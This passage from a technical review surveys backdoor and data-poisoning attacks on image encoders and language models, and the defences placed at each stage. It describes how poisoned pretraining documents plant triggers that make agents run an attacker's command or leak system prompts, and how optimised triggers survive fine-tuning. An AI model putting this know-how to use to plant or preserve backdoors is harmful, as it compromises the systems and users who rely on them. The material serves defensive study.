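When the attacker had used other reviews, full fine-tuning left less of the backdoor than LoRA in every test on all three models, by 11 to 86 percentage points. LLaMA was slightly more accurate on clean reviews after LoRA, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen LoRA and kept more of the backdoor.

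The advantage of full fine-tuning nearly disappeared for two of the three triggers when the attacker had the user's data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrites less when the data stay the same. This is plausible because a model that already fits the data barely changes, as in the cleaning experiments. But in BERT, the rare-word backdoor survived full fine-tuning less well when the attacker had the user's data (45.80%) than when they had other reviews (77.63%).

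Networks tend to lose earlier behaviour as they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhao and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning makes the model forget the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, while methods that train fewer parameters change too little to break it. The two versions of P-tuning offer some support. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, average attack success was 90.43% with P-tuning v1 but 58.83% with P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters. The versions also add parameters in different places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training more of them.

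LoRA's result does not follow from the span argument alone. Under full fine-tuning, a layer's response to a direction v orthogonal to all its training inputs stays fixed. That response can change under LoRA because A starts at random values, so Av is generally not zero, and the response changes by BAv once training moves B away from zero. Within a single layer, LoRA could therefore disturb an unseen trigger more than full fine-tuning does. Full fine-tuning presumably causes more forgetting because its total change across all the layers is much larger.

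Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the same triggers succeed on unpoisoned models, a comparison needed to interpret their lowest success rates. In RoBERTa, the fixed-sentence backdoor had a success rate of 9.35% after full fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues measured 8.9% for an unpoisoned BERT on the same reviews, though with a different trigger, so little or nothing of RoBERTa's backdoor may have remained.

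The learning rate also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that it affected attack success more than the other settings they varied. Li, Song and colleagues had earlier found that even a backdoor mainly in BERT's upper layers could survive full fine-tuning at an ordinary learning rate. Comparisons of tuning methods therefore partly reflect the learning rates that researchers chose for each method.

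### Poisoned documents in the pretraining data

In those tests, the attacker retrained a finished model for the task the user would later train it on. An attacker who only publishes text on the web has much less control, and the poison must survive the rest of pretraining as well as everything that follows.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this by pretraining models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 7 billion weights, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from poisoned documents written as conversations. The researchers then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

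| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger produced gibberish |
| Make the model repeat its prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Make the model favour a product or a false fact | No | Models consistently leaned towards the attacker's choice |
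| Make the model answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The researchers counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a lenient standard for the attacks that produced only a tendency, but the gibberish attack meets a much stricter one. It persisted even when they cut the poison to 0.001% of the tokens.

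The attack may have failed on harmful requests because the poisoned documents took those requests from the same dataset that the researchers used for safety training. Safety training therefore taught the models the opposite response to very similar requests without the trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest another possibility, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. Even though the attack failed, the trigger often made the models produce broken text, so the poison still affected them.

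For captioned images, Carlini and Terzis found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same for text on a larger scale. They pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

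These figures describe the models straight after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune them into chatbots, so the 250-document figure shows how much poisoned data can plant a backdoor but gives little evidence about whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues did test persistence under further clean pretraining, using a different backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German when triggered. After attack success had reached nearly 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and attack success slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

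The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the poison was in the target data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, attack success stayed about the same whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones, so adding clean data gave little protection.

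### A backdoor that clean training activated

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful one in agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run the attacker's program.

They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then trained the models only on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The first two stages updated every weight. Attack success is the share of prompts for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

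For the 4-billion-weight model and the most effective kind of poison, full fine-tuning on clean data raised average attack success from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests and issue commands, and that the backdoor could take effect once clean training taught the model that format. Something similar happened with the frozen image encoders in Saha and colleagues' experiments, where more clean labelled images led to more false positives.

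Unpoisoned models never issued the command, so the poison clearly caused the behaviour. But the 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts worked. In a single attempt, the agent issued the command 50.9% of the time.

Other versions of the attack succeeded much less often. The most successful version used an ordinary file path containing a company's name as the trigger, and its poisoned documents described the link between trigger and command in plain prose. With a string of rare characters as the trigger instead, success over 32 tries was 10.5%. When the documents imitated conversations instead of describing the link, it was 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare characters.

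Hu and colleagues think that imitated conversations teach a pattern of response, which later clean conversations overwrite. A document that states a rule may instead give the model something more like a belief, which clean training on tool use does not correct. They did not test this possible explanation separately. It can't apply to every behaviour, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues also used imitated conversations and three of their four attacks persisted.

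Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the final attack success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The 51.9% figure is an average of three training runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so chance differences between runs also had a large effect.

Attack success also depended on the amount of poison. With the rare-character trigger and one run per dose, it fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which is still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. An attacker who wants a specific action to survive all of an agent's training may therefore need far more poison than one who only wants to disrupt a freshly pretrained model.

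### Fine-tuning on one task after another

Developers often fine-tune a language model more than once. Cui and colleagues simulated this with small Qwen and Llama models that they had trained to give a fixed refusal whenever a film review contained the trigger. They fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, and then on programming and maths problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

One trigger consisted of rare words. The other consisted of words chosen to bring the backdoor gradient closer to the clean one. The table gives attack success, which is how often reviews with the trigger produced the refusal.

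| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Rare words | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Optimised words | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Optimised words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
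| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Optimised words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary backdoors almost vanished, while those designed to persist hardly weakened. Estimates of how well backdoors survive in language models therefore depend heavily on whether the attacker had access to the model when choosing the trigger. Someone who only publishes poisoned web pages may not have that access.

Cui and colleagues also compared ways of carrying out the second round of fine-tuning. They used the 1.5-billion-weight model and the optimised trigger throughout.

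| Second round of fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on maths | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on the new tasks | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| The same, with clean reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Partial fine-tuning, with some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Freezing some of the weights preserved the backdoor, as the LoRA results would suggest. But the middle row also shows 100% success, even though the researchers updated every weight in that run. In both runs, the model stayed better at judging reviews, the task to which the attacker had attached the backdoor. Cui and colleagues conclude that efforts to preserve an old skill can also preserve the backdoor. They did not test LoRA or prompt tuning. Their frozen model also learned little about programming, so it would have been a poor choice for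 a developer who needed that skill.

### A trigger made of length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) when the input reaches a certain length, whatever words it contains. They planted the backdoor using programming requests and then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic.

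Attack success fell to about 40%. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the remaining backdoor. This result comes from a single pair of tasks, which is too little to treat 40% as a typical survival rate.

The trigger is also unusual because it depends on length, which every text has. Some of the clean news articles were probably long enough to meet the condition, and the correct answer for them was a topic. Training on those articles could therefore work directly against the backdoor, which clean training can't do when the trigger is a rare word that never appears in the target data.

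The same property makes the trigger easy to learn from poisoned target data. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using only a clean model's last-layer features. It scored an AUC of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. So the model represents length before any poisoning, much as ordinary image encoders respond to conspicuous patterns.

When Wen and colleagues poisoned the news data itself, the backdoor succeeded 96.88% of the time with full fine-tuning and 100% of the time with LoRA at each of three widths. A clean model gave the attacker's answer 25% of the time. *SCOUT* found that language models were less susceptible to poisoned target data under LoRA, but training fewer weights offers no protection when the features already contain the trigger.

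### What changes when the output layer stays

In image models, replacing the head often stopped a backdoor even when the encoder was still poisoned. Language models that keep their output layer lack this protection.

In the worked example, a sticker that moved only feature 2 was harmless with a new head. It would still work if the developer kept a poisoned head, because clean signs never change the weight on that feature. The output layer of a language model behaves in a similar way. If token c is a wrong answer for a training example x, the gradient for its output weights w_c is

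p_c φ(x),

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to c. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so if c appears only in the attacker's output, p_c is tiny on clean text. At a probability of 0.0001, the weights for c receive a ten-thousandth of the correction they would get if the model were certain of c. If c is also a common word, clean examples will sometimes have it as the right answer and reinforce it. Either way, clean training mostly has to weaken the backdoor earlier in the network, by changing what the trigger does to the features. (The calculation is less clean in models such as Hu and colleagues' Qwen3, which use one matrix both to read tokens and to score them.)

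Keeping the output layer also gives the attacker more control over the result than they would have if they poisoned an image encoder without knowing the later labels. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker chose an exact command before pretraining, and the finished agent issued it after three stages of clean training.

Small updates preserved more of a backdoor, but some of the persistence that Zhao and colleagues attribute to the tuning method may depend on the task staying the same. LoRA left LLaMA's backdoors at 71% to 100% when users trained the model on the task the attacker had poisoned. It weakened a visible-patch backdoor in CLIP much more when Li, Wang and colleagues adapted the model to new image datasets, which changed both the task and the source of the images.

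The effect of LoRA is harder to predict when the poison enters during pretraining. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger as the model learned from clean training to act as an agent. LoRA would have changed the poisoned weights less, but the model might also have learned less of the behaviour that the backdoor depended on.

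## Where to place defences

A developer can apply defences to the pretraining data, the finished encoder, the adaptation process or the target data. No defence at a single stage works against every kind of poison, so the choice depends on what the developer can trust.

| What the developer trusts | Where poison may be | What can remove it | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both datasets | An encoder that somebody tampered with | Training a new encoder on the trusted data | Filtering either dataset |
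| Only the target data | The pretraining data, and so the encoder | Filtering and special training before release; sometimes full fine-tuning | Filtering the target data; linear probing |
| Only the encoder | The target data | Filtering the target data | Anything done before the encoder's release |
| Neither | Either or both | Cleaning the data and the encoder together during adaptation | A defence that covers only one of them |

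The first row is less safe than it sounds, because someone can still tamper with the encoder's weights. Feng, Tao and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) that anyone with the whole pretraining dataset could train a new encoder. Few developers with 2,000 photographs of signs can afford to train on 14 million images, so most have to treat a downloaded encoder as suspect.

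### Before release

The organisation that trains the encoder has the pretraining images and can try to filter out the poisoned ones, but the filter has to catch nearly all of them. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked about half the time with 300 poisoned pairs, almost regardless of the size of the dataset. If an attacker planted 3,000 pairs, a filter that caught 90% of them would still leave 300.

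Poisoned images become easier to spot once training has begun, because the encoder starts to give images with the same trigger similar features. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use this to defend contrastive pretraining while it is still running. After each pass through the data, their method measures the distance d_k(x) from each image's features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour. The density around the image is then

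1 / d_k(x).

The method flags images in the densest places as suspects. Clean images can also cluster, so it compares each suspect with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. A clean suspect usually lies near the known images of some class, while a poisoned one lies far from all of them. The method keeps images on the list of suspects if it flags them in repeated passes, then adds other images with similar features to catch any poison it missed.

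By this point the encoder has already learned part of the backdoor. The method therefore trains it briefly on the suspects alone, to push their features apart, by minimising

−(average distance between the suspects' features) + λ · (average squared length of those features).

The second term stops the features from growing without limit. Pretraining then continues on the remaining images, with the learning rate reset to its starting value.

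The table shows results for encoders that Zhu and colleagues pretrained with SimCLR. The CTRL attack poisoned 1% of the pretraining data. The two older defences delete images from dense clusters after training, then retrain. One of them also prunes suspicious-looking encoder channels.

| Pretraining data | Attack success, no defence | Filter and retrain | Filter, retrain and prune | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
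| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |

Across these and two other pretraining methods, attack success with DIFT never exceeded 5.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Without the step that pushes the features apart, attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4%. Finding the poison and continuing to train on cleaner data did not alone undo what the encoder had learned, much as clean retraining often failed to remove a backdoor in the cleaning experiments.

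The method needs ten clean images per class, which is easy to arrange for CIFAR-10 but harder for images from the web, which have no predefined list of classes. The tests also used a poisoning rate of 1%, and the paper's theoretical analysis predicts tighter clusters with more poison and a stronger trigger. Saha and colleagues' attack on ImageNet used a rate of 0.1%, and poison that sparse might not stand out as clearly.

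Researchers also disagree about the signal itself. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) write in *DEFUSE* that the local-density pattern behind an earlier detector does not hold for backdoors in contrastive encoders trained on images alone, the kind DIFT protects. The earlier detector measures density differently, so both claims could be true, but defenders shouldn't assume that every attack produces dense clusters.

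### On receiving an encoder

A developer can test a downloaded encoder without seeing its training data. DECREE, a method proposed by Feng and colleagues, needs no labels and no knowledge of the attacker's class. It works because a strong backdoor gives all images with the trigger nearly the same features. For 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the images' features from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

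The developer doesn't have the trigger, so DECREE searches for one. It blends a pattern t into each image x using a mask m, whose entries run from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it):

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t.

DECREE searches for the smallest mask that raises the average similarity above 0.99. A pattern covering nearly all of every image would do this in any encoder, so DECREE flags an encoder only if a pattern less than a tenth of the largest possible size is enough.

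Feng and colleagues tested the detector DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 with backdoors and 2 of the 111 clean ones. It took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder in the timing tests, and it also worked with images from a dataset other than the one used for pretraining.

Scanning a finished classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder. In one experiment, two older scanners checked three classifiers built on the same backdoored encoder. They found the backdoor only in the classifier for house numbers, the task that contained the attacker's target class.

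These detection rates come from strong backdoors. For attacks targeting a chosen image, the researchers kept only encoders with at least 99% attack success. They then simulated an attacker who knew about DECREE by training an encoder to keep the features of triggered images apart. That encoder escaped detection, but its attack success on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE may also fail on triggers spread over the whole image and on stealthier attacks.

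A backdoor that shifts features without making them identical could also escape detection. In the worked example, the sticker moves the two signs' features from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (4, 1) and (2, 1). The shifted features have a cosine similarity of 0.976, just under DECREE's threshold, yet the sticker still flips the predicted class of the speed-limit sign after linear probing.

The developer can check each incoming image instead of judging the encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order, running every version through the encoder. A clean image's features change gradually as more of it is covered, whereas the features of an image with a trigger hardly change until the covering disables the trigger, and then change abruptly.

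To detect the jump, the method sets a distance threshold equal to the average distance among the features of the first five versions, multiplied by a fixed factor. It then takes the first three-quarters of the sequence and groups the versions whose features lie within that threshold of one another. If there is more than one group, the image probably contains a trigger. The method needs no training and no other images.

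In the table, 5% of the test images carried a trigger. Clean accuracy counts every clean image that the method rejects as an error.

| Encoder and task | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
| ResNet-34, German signs | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
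| CLIP with a ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
| CLIP with a Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 95.8% | 25.8% | 99.99% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |

The method stops most attacks but rejects roughly one clean image in four or five. For the Vision Transformer, only about one flagged image in six would contain a trigger, even if 5% of all images did. If one image in a thousand had a trigger, only about one flagged image in 270 would contain one. The method would be unusable in a car, which would ignore a quarter of all signs, but it might be usable in a system that can send flagged images to a person. Huang and colleagues show that a larger factor reduces false alarms but catches somewhat fewer triggers.

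Screening took about 0.2 seconds per image with CLIP on a powerful graphics card. With the Vision Transformer, it failed completely once JPEG compression reduced image quality below 40 out of 100. Screening also leaves the backdoor in place, so the developer has to keep screening for as long as the system is in use.

**Comparing with a trusted encoder.** Two other methods from 2026 compare the suspect encoder with one or more reference encoders. DEFUSE trains an image generator to rebuild a picture from the suspect encoder's features, and uses a reference encoder to check whether the rebuilt picture shows the same thing as the original. If a photograph of a speed-limit sign is rebuilt as a stop sign, the input probably contains a trigger. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, instead train a small network to check directly whether the suspect encoder's features fit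 those of several reference encoders.

Both methods work only as well as the reference encoder. A developer who has a trusted encoder might build the classifier on it instead, unless the suspect encoder suits the task much better. Encoders from different makers may also have been trained on the same poisoned web pages, and could then give the same wrong result for a triggered image.

### During adaptation

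Someone who trusts the photographs of signs but not the encoder can try to weaken a backdoor while training on those photographs. Full fine-tuning needs no extra data, but it takes more memory than many users have and can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar images. It often weakens backdoors planted only through poisoned pretraining data, but is less effective when an attacker has designed the encoder's backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

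Re-initialising the head takes almost no effort, and anyone moving an image encoder to new classes does it anyway. When the classes stay the same and the poisoning rate is low, the backdoor often still works afterwards. Even after Feature Shift Tuning, the backdoor was easy to restore.

Another option is distillation, which trains a fresh encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean images. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a fifth of the clean target data. On German traffic signs, it cut one attack's success rate from 99.6% to 1.6%, but accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.3%. On house numbers, the same attack still succeeded 32% of the time. Distillation also requires enough computing power to train a whole encoder.

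Adding a suspected trigger to correctly labelled target images takes little extra data, because the developer can paste it onto existing photographs. In Salman and colleagues' tests, this removed the backdoor only when combined with full fine-tuning, and it requires a good guess at the trigger. A scan such as DECREE could supply a candidate, but the candidate may differ from the real trigger. Abad and colleagues found that other patterns often still worked after training against the known trigger.

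### Poisoned target data and a trusted encoder

When the encoder is clean but some of the photographs may be poisoned, defenders filter the target data instead. Aghakhani and colleagues tested two simple filters against their Bullseye attack.

For each image, the nearest-neighbour filter finds the k training images with the closest features and discards the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. Bullseye's poisons are labelled "ship" but have features close to those of a frog, so most of their neighbours are frogs and the filter discards the poisons. The centroid filter averages the features of each class and discards a fixed fraction of the images in that class, starting with those farthest from the average.

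The developer used linear probing on a target dataset of 500 images. The table gives the smallest removal tested that reduced attack success to 0.25% or less.

| Poisons | Attack success, no filter | Images removed, nearest-neighbour | Images removed, centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1% of the data) | 42.5% | 26 (5%) | 50 (10%) |
| 10 (2% of the data) | 57.75% | 31 (6%) | 100 (20%) |

With five poisons, about four in five images discarded by the nearest-neighbour filter were clean. The centroid filter discarded more clean images and became ineffective as the number of poisons grew. Against 25 poisons, discarding 40% of the dataset lowered attack success only from 75% to 70%, because the surviving poisons made up a larger share of the remaining data.

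The nearest-neighbour filter worked reliably when k was about twice the number of poisons, but it tends to fail once the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's true class. The sign developer has 50 photographs per class on average, and fewer of rare signs, so an attacker might need only a few dozen poisons to hide an attack on a rare sign. The filter also does worse when the target belongs to none of the classes, because its poisons are then not surrounded by images from another class.

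Both filters rely on the encoder's features, which may be unreliable if the encoder is poisoned too. In the worked example, suppose the attacker puts a sticker on a speed-limit sign and labels it "stop". With the clean encoder whose trigger column is (0, 1), the stickered sign has features (−1, 1). These are a distance of 1 from ordinary speed-limit signs and 2.2 from ordinary stop signs, so the nearest-neighbour filter would detect the wrong label.

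With the poisoned encoder, whose trigger column is (3, 1), the same photograph has the features (2, 1). It is 1.4 from the stop signs and 3.2 from the speed-limit signs. Its false label matches its nearest neighbours, so the filter keeps the photograph. An attacker who puts the same trigger in both datasets could use the encoder to hide the poisoned photographs from the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues tested only clean encoders, so how often this would happen in real networks is unknown. One precaution is to compute the features for filtering with a second encoder from an unrelated source.

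**Linear probing makes poison harder to find.** A clean encoder doesn't guarantee good filtering either. Zhang and colleagues planted mislabelled, triggered images in CIFAR-10, trained only a three-layer head on a clean encoder, and ran six published detectors, not including the two above. A patch attack that succeeded 92% of the time before filtering still succeeded 59% to 92% of the time after filtering and retraining. One detector, which clusters each class's features, found 72% of the images with a visible patch but none of those with a blended pattern.

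Most of these detectors rely on training to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Full fine-tuning on the poisoned data separated them clearly, but training only the head blurred the boundary. Freezing the encoder therefore limits what the model can learn from poisoned images, but it also makes those images harder to find with detectors designed for full training.

**Guarantees for the head.** Filters can miss poison, so some researchers prefer methods with provable guarantees. For each test image, these methods calculate a certified poisoning size, which is the number of training examples an attacker could add, delete or change without altering the prediction. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, measured how much a clean CLIP encoder helps these methods.

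The simplest method classifies an image by a vote among its K nearest training images. If the winning class has K_a votes and the runner-up K_b, then, leaving aside a rule for ties, the certified size is

⌈(K_a − K_b) / 2⌉ − 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Suppose 70 of the 100 nearest photographs show stop signs and 30 show speed-limit signs. Changing one photograph can at worst turn a stop vote into a speed-limit vote, which closes the gap by two. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 49 and the prediction stands.

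The other method, bagging, trains 1,000 classifiers on small random samples of the target data and takes a majority vote. A few poisoned photographs end up in only some of the samples, so they can change only some of the votes.

Nearest neighbours and bagging both need good features, because images with similar pixels often show different things, and a network trained from scratch on a few dozen images is rarely accurate. The table gives results for STL-10, which has 5,000 training images in ten classes. "No encoder" means that nearest neighbours uses hand-designed image features and bagging uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The certified size is an average over the test images that the classifier gets right.

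| Method | Accuracy, no encoder | Accuracy, CLIP encoder | Certified size, no encoder | Certified size, CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 23.0% | 96.3% | 14.3 | 138.7 |
| Bagging | 55.9% | 97.9% | 5.0 | 70.3 |

An ordinary linear probe reached 98.5% on the same data, so the guarantee barely lowered accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy fell further, from 75.1% with an ordinary probe to 62.9% with bagging, and the average certified size was only 19.5 out of 100,000 training images.

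Linear probing suits bagging well. On STL-10, it gave nearly the same accuracy and certified size as full fine-tuning, but training took 141 seconds instead of 1,860, and the 1,000 classifiers needed 22 megabytes of storage instead of about 338 gigabytes.

Liu and colleagues assume a clean encoder, and their proof gives no protection without one. It guarantees that poisoned photographs don't change the prediction that clean photographs would have produced. With the poisoned encoder in the worked example, every head trained on clean signs would classify the stickered speed-limit sign as a stop sign, so the vote would be unanimously wrong and still have a large certified size.

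### When neither source is trusted

Zhang and colleagues designed Trusted Core Bootstrapping for developers who can trust neither the encoder nor the photographs and can train only a small part of the network. It starts with a few examples that are very likely clean and gradually builds up from them, rather than searching for poison.

1. **Choose the first clean images.** The method trains a head on all the target data and records each image's features at several layers. For each class, it keeps images that belong to the largest cluster at every layer. It then picks the 1% whose nearest neighbours from the same class change least from layer to layer. This assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in every class.
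2. **Find more of them.** It trains a new head on the untrusted images while also training on the chosen ones with random wrong labels. This spoils the head's ability to recognise ordinary content, but not its response to a trigger. Images that the head now gets most wrong are therefore likely to be clean, and they join the trusted set. The method repeats this until the set holds up to a fifth of the data.
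3. **Find the suspect parts of the encoder.** It deliberately worsens performance by changing only the encoder's normalisation weights, which make up less than 1% of the total. It then learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel (a group of weights that produces one feature within a layer) so as to restore accuracy on the trusted images. The 10% of channels that help least become suspects.
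4. **Retrain.** It resets the suspect channels and the head to random values and trains them on the trusted images. It then adds more images in stages, starting with those the model already classifies well, and stops at 90% of the data.

The first step chose only clean images in 212 of 225 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. The next table shows how well the whole method worked on clean target data against BadEncoder, an attack by someone who controls the encoder's training.

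| New task | Encoder's original data | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 99.6% → 3.9% | 80.8% → 90.9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 97.6% → 3.8% | 65.4% → 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 98.9% → 5.2% | 70.6% → 60.7% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 98.5% → 4.3% | 76.6% → 55.2% |

Attack success also stayed below 10% when only the target data were poisoned and when both sources contained the same trigger. Another test used two independent attackers, with house numbers as the new task. The success rate fell from 89.0% to 9.2% for the attack through the encoder and from 93.9% to 2.6% for the attack through the photographs.

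In the "before" classifiers, only the head was trained. The method also retrains a tenth of the channels, which helps when the encoder's original features suit the new task badly, so the accuracy gains don't mean that the defence itself improves a classifier.

The losses matter more for the sign developer. Accuracy fell by 21 points on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the shortage of data. With 50 photographs per class, 1% of a class is half a photograph, so the developer would have to choose the first images by a looser standard or collect more photographs.

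The stopping point also needs care. Against a blended pattern on CIFAR-10, stopping at 90% of the data let in 13 poisoned images and left attack success at 5.9%, while stopping at 95% let in 88 and brought attack success back up to 79.4%. A developer can't measure these numbers without knowing the trigger.

An attacker who fully knows the method's first step, the encoder and the target data can defeat the method. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attacker, who designed a trigger to imitate, at several layers, the features of the images most likely to be clean. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 255, the attack succeeded 13.4% of the time after the defence. With a limit of 16, the method selected 38 poisoned images as clean, and the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time.

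The method needs only about 18 minutes and 5 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. It also worked on a Vision Transformer, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested it on language models.

### Whether defence belongs upstream

Zhu and colleagues argue for defending during pretraining because removing a backdoor from a finished encoder usually requires expensive retraining or pruning that harms accuracy. The linear theory adds another reason, since the pretraining data contain the trigger and a later developer's clean photographs usually don't. The encoder's maker can work directly on the poisoned images, as DIFT does, while later developers have to guess what those images looked like.

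It is also efficient for the maker to clean the encoder once, because the developers who use it, who may number in the thousands, then don't have to. Many of them can train only a head and would pass the poison on. Some have tasks that lack the attacker's target class, so their own scans would find nothing.

Cleaning at the source depends on the maker being honest and competent, and the developer has little way to check. Users typically can't inspect the pretraining data, as Chen and colleagues note in their case for testing encoders from outside. Companies often keep the data secret for commercial or privacy reasons. A maker who planted the backdoor won't remove it, and cleaning at the source doesn't stop a third party from later uploading an altered copy. Against these attackers, the first useful defence is a check by the person who receives the encoder.

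Poison in the target data enters after the upstream work is finished, so a head trained on a clean encoder can still learn a conspicuous trigger or misclassify one chosen photograph. Schwarzschild and colleagues found in their benchmark that a widely shared encoder even makes attacks on a chosen photograph easier.

The encoder's maker is therefore best placed to deal with poison that outsiders slip into the pretraining data, but cannot protect the later stages. The sign developer should still scan the downloaded encoder, and should filter the 2,000 photographs even if the encoder's maker was careful.
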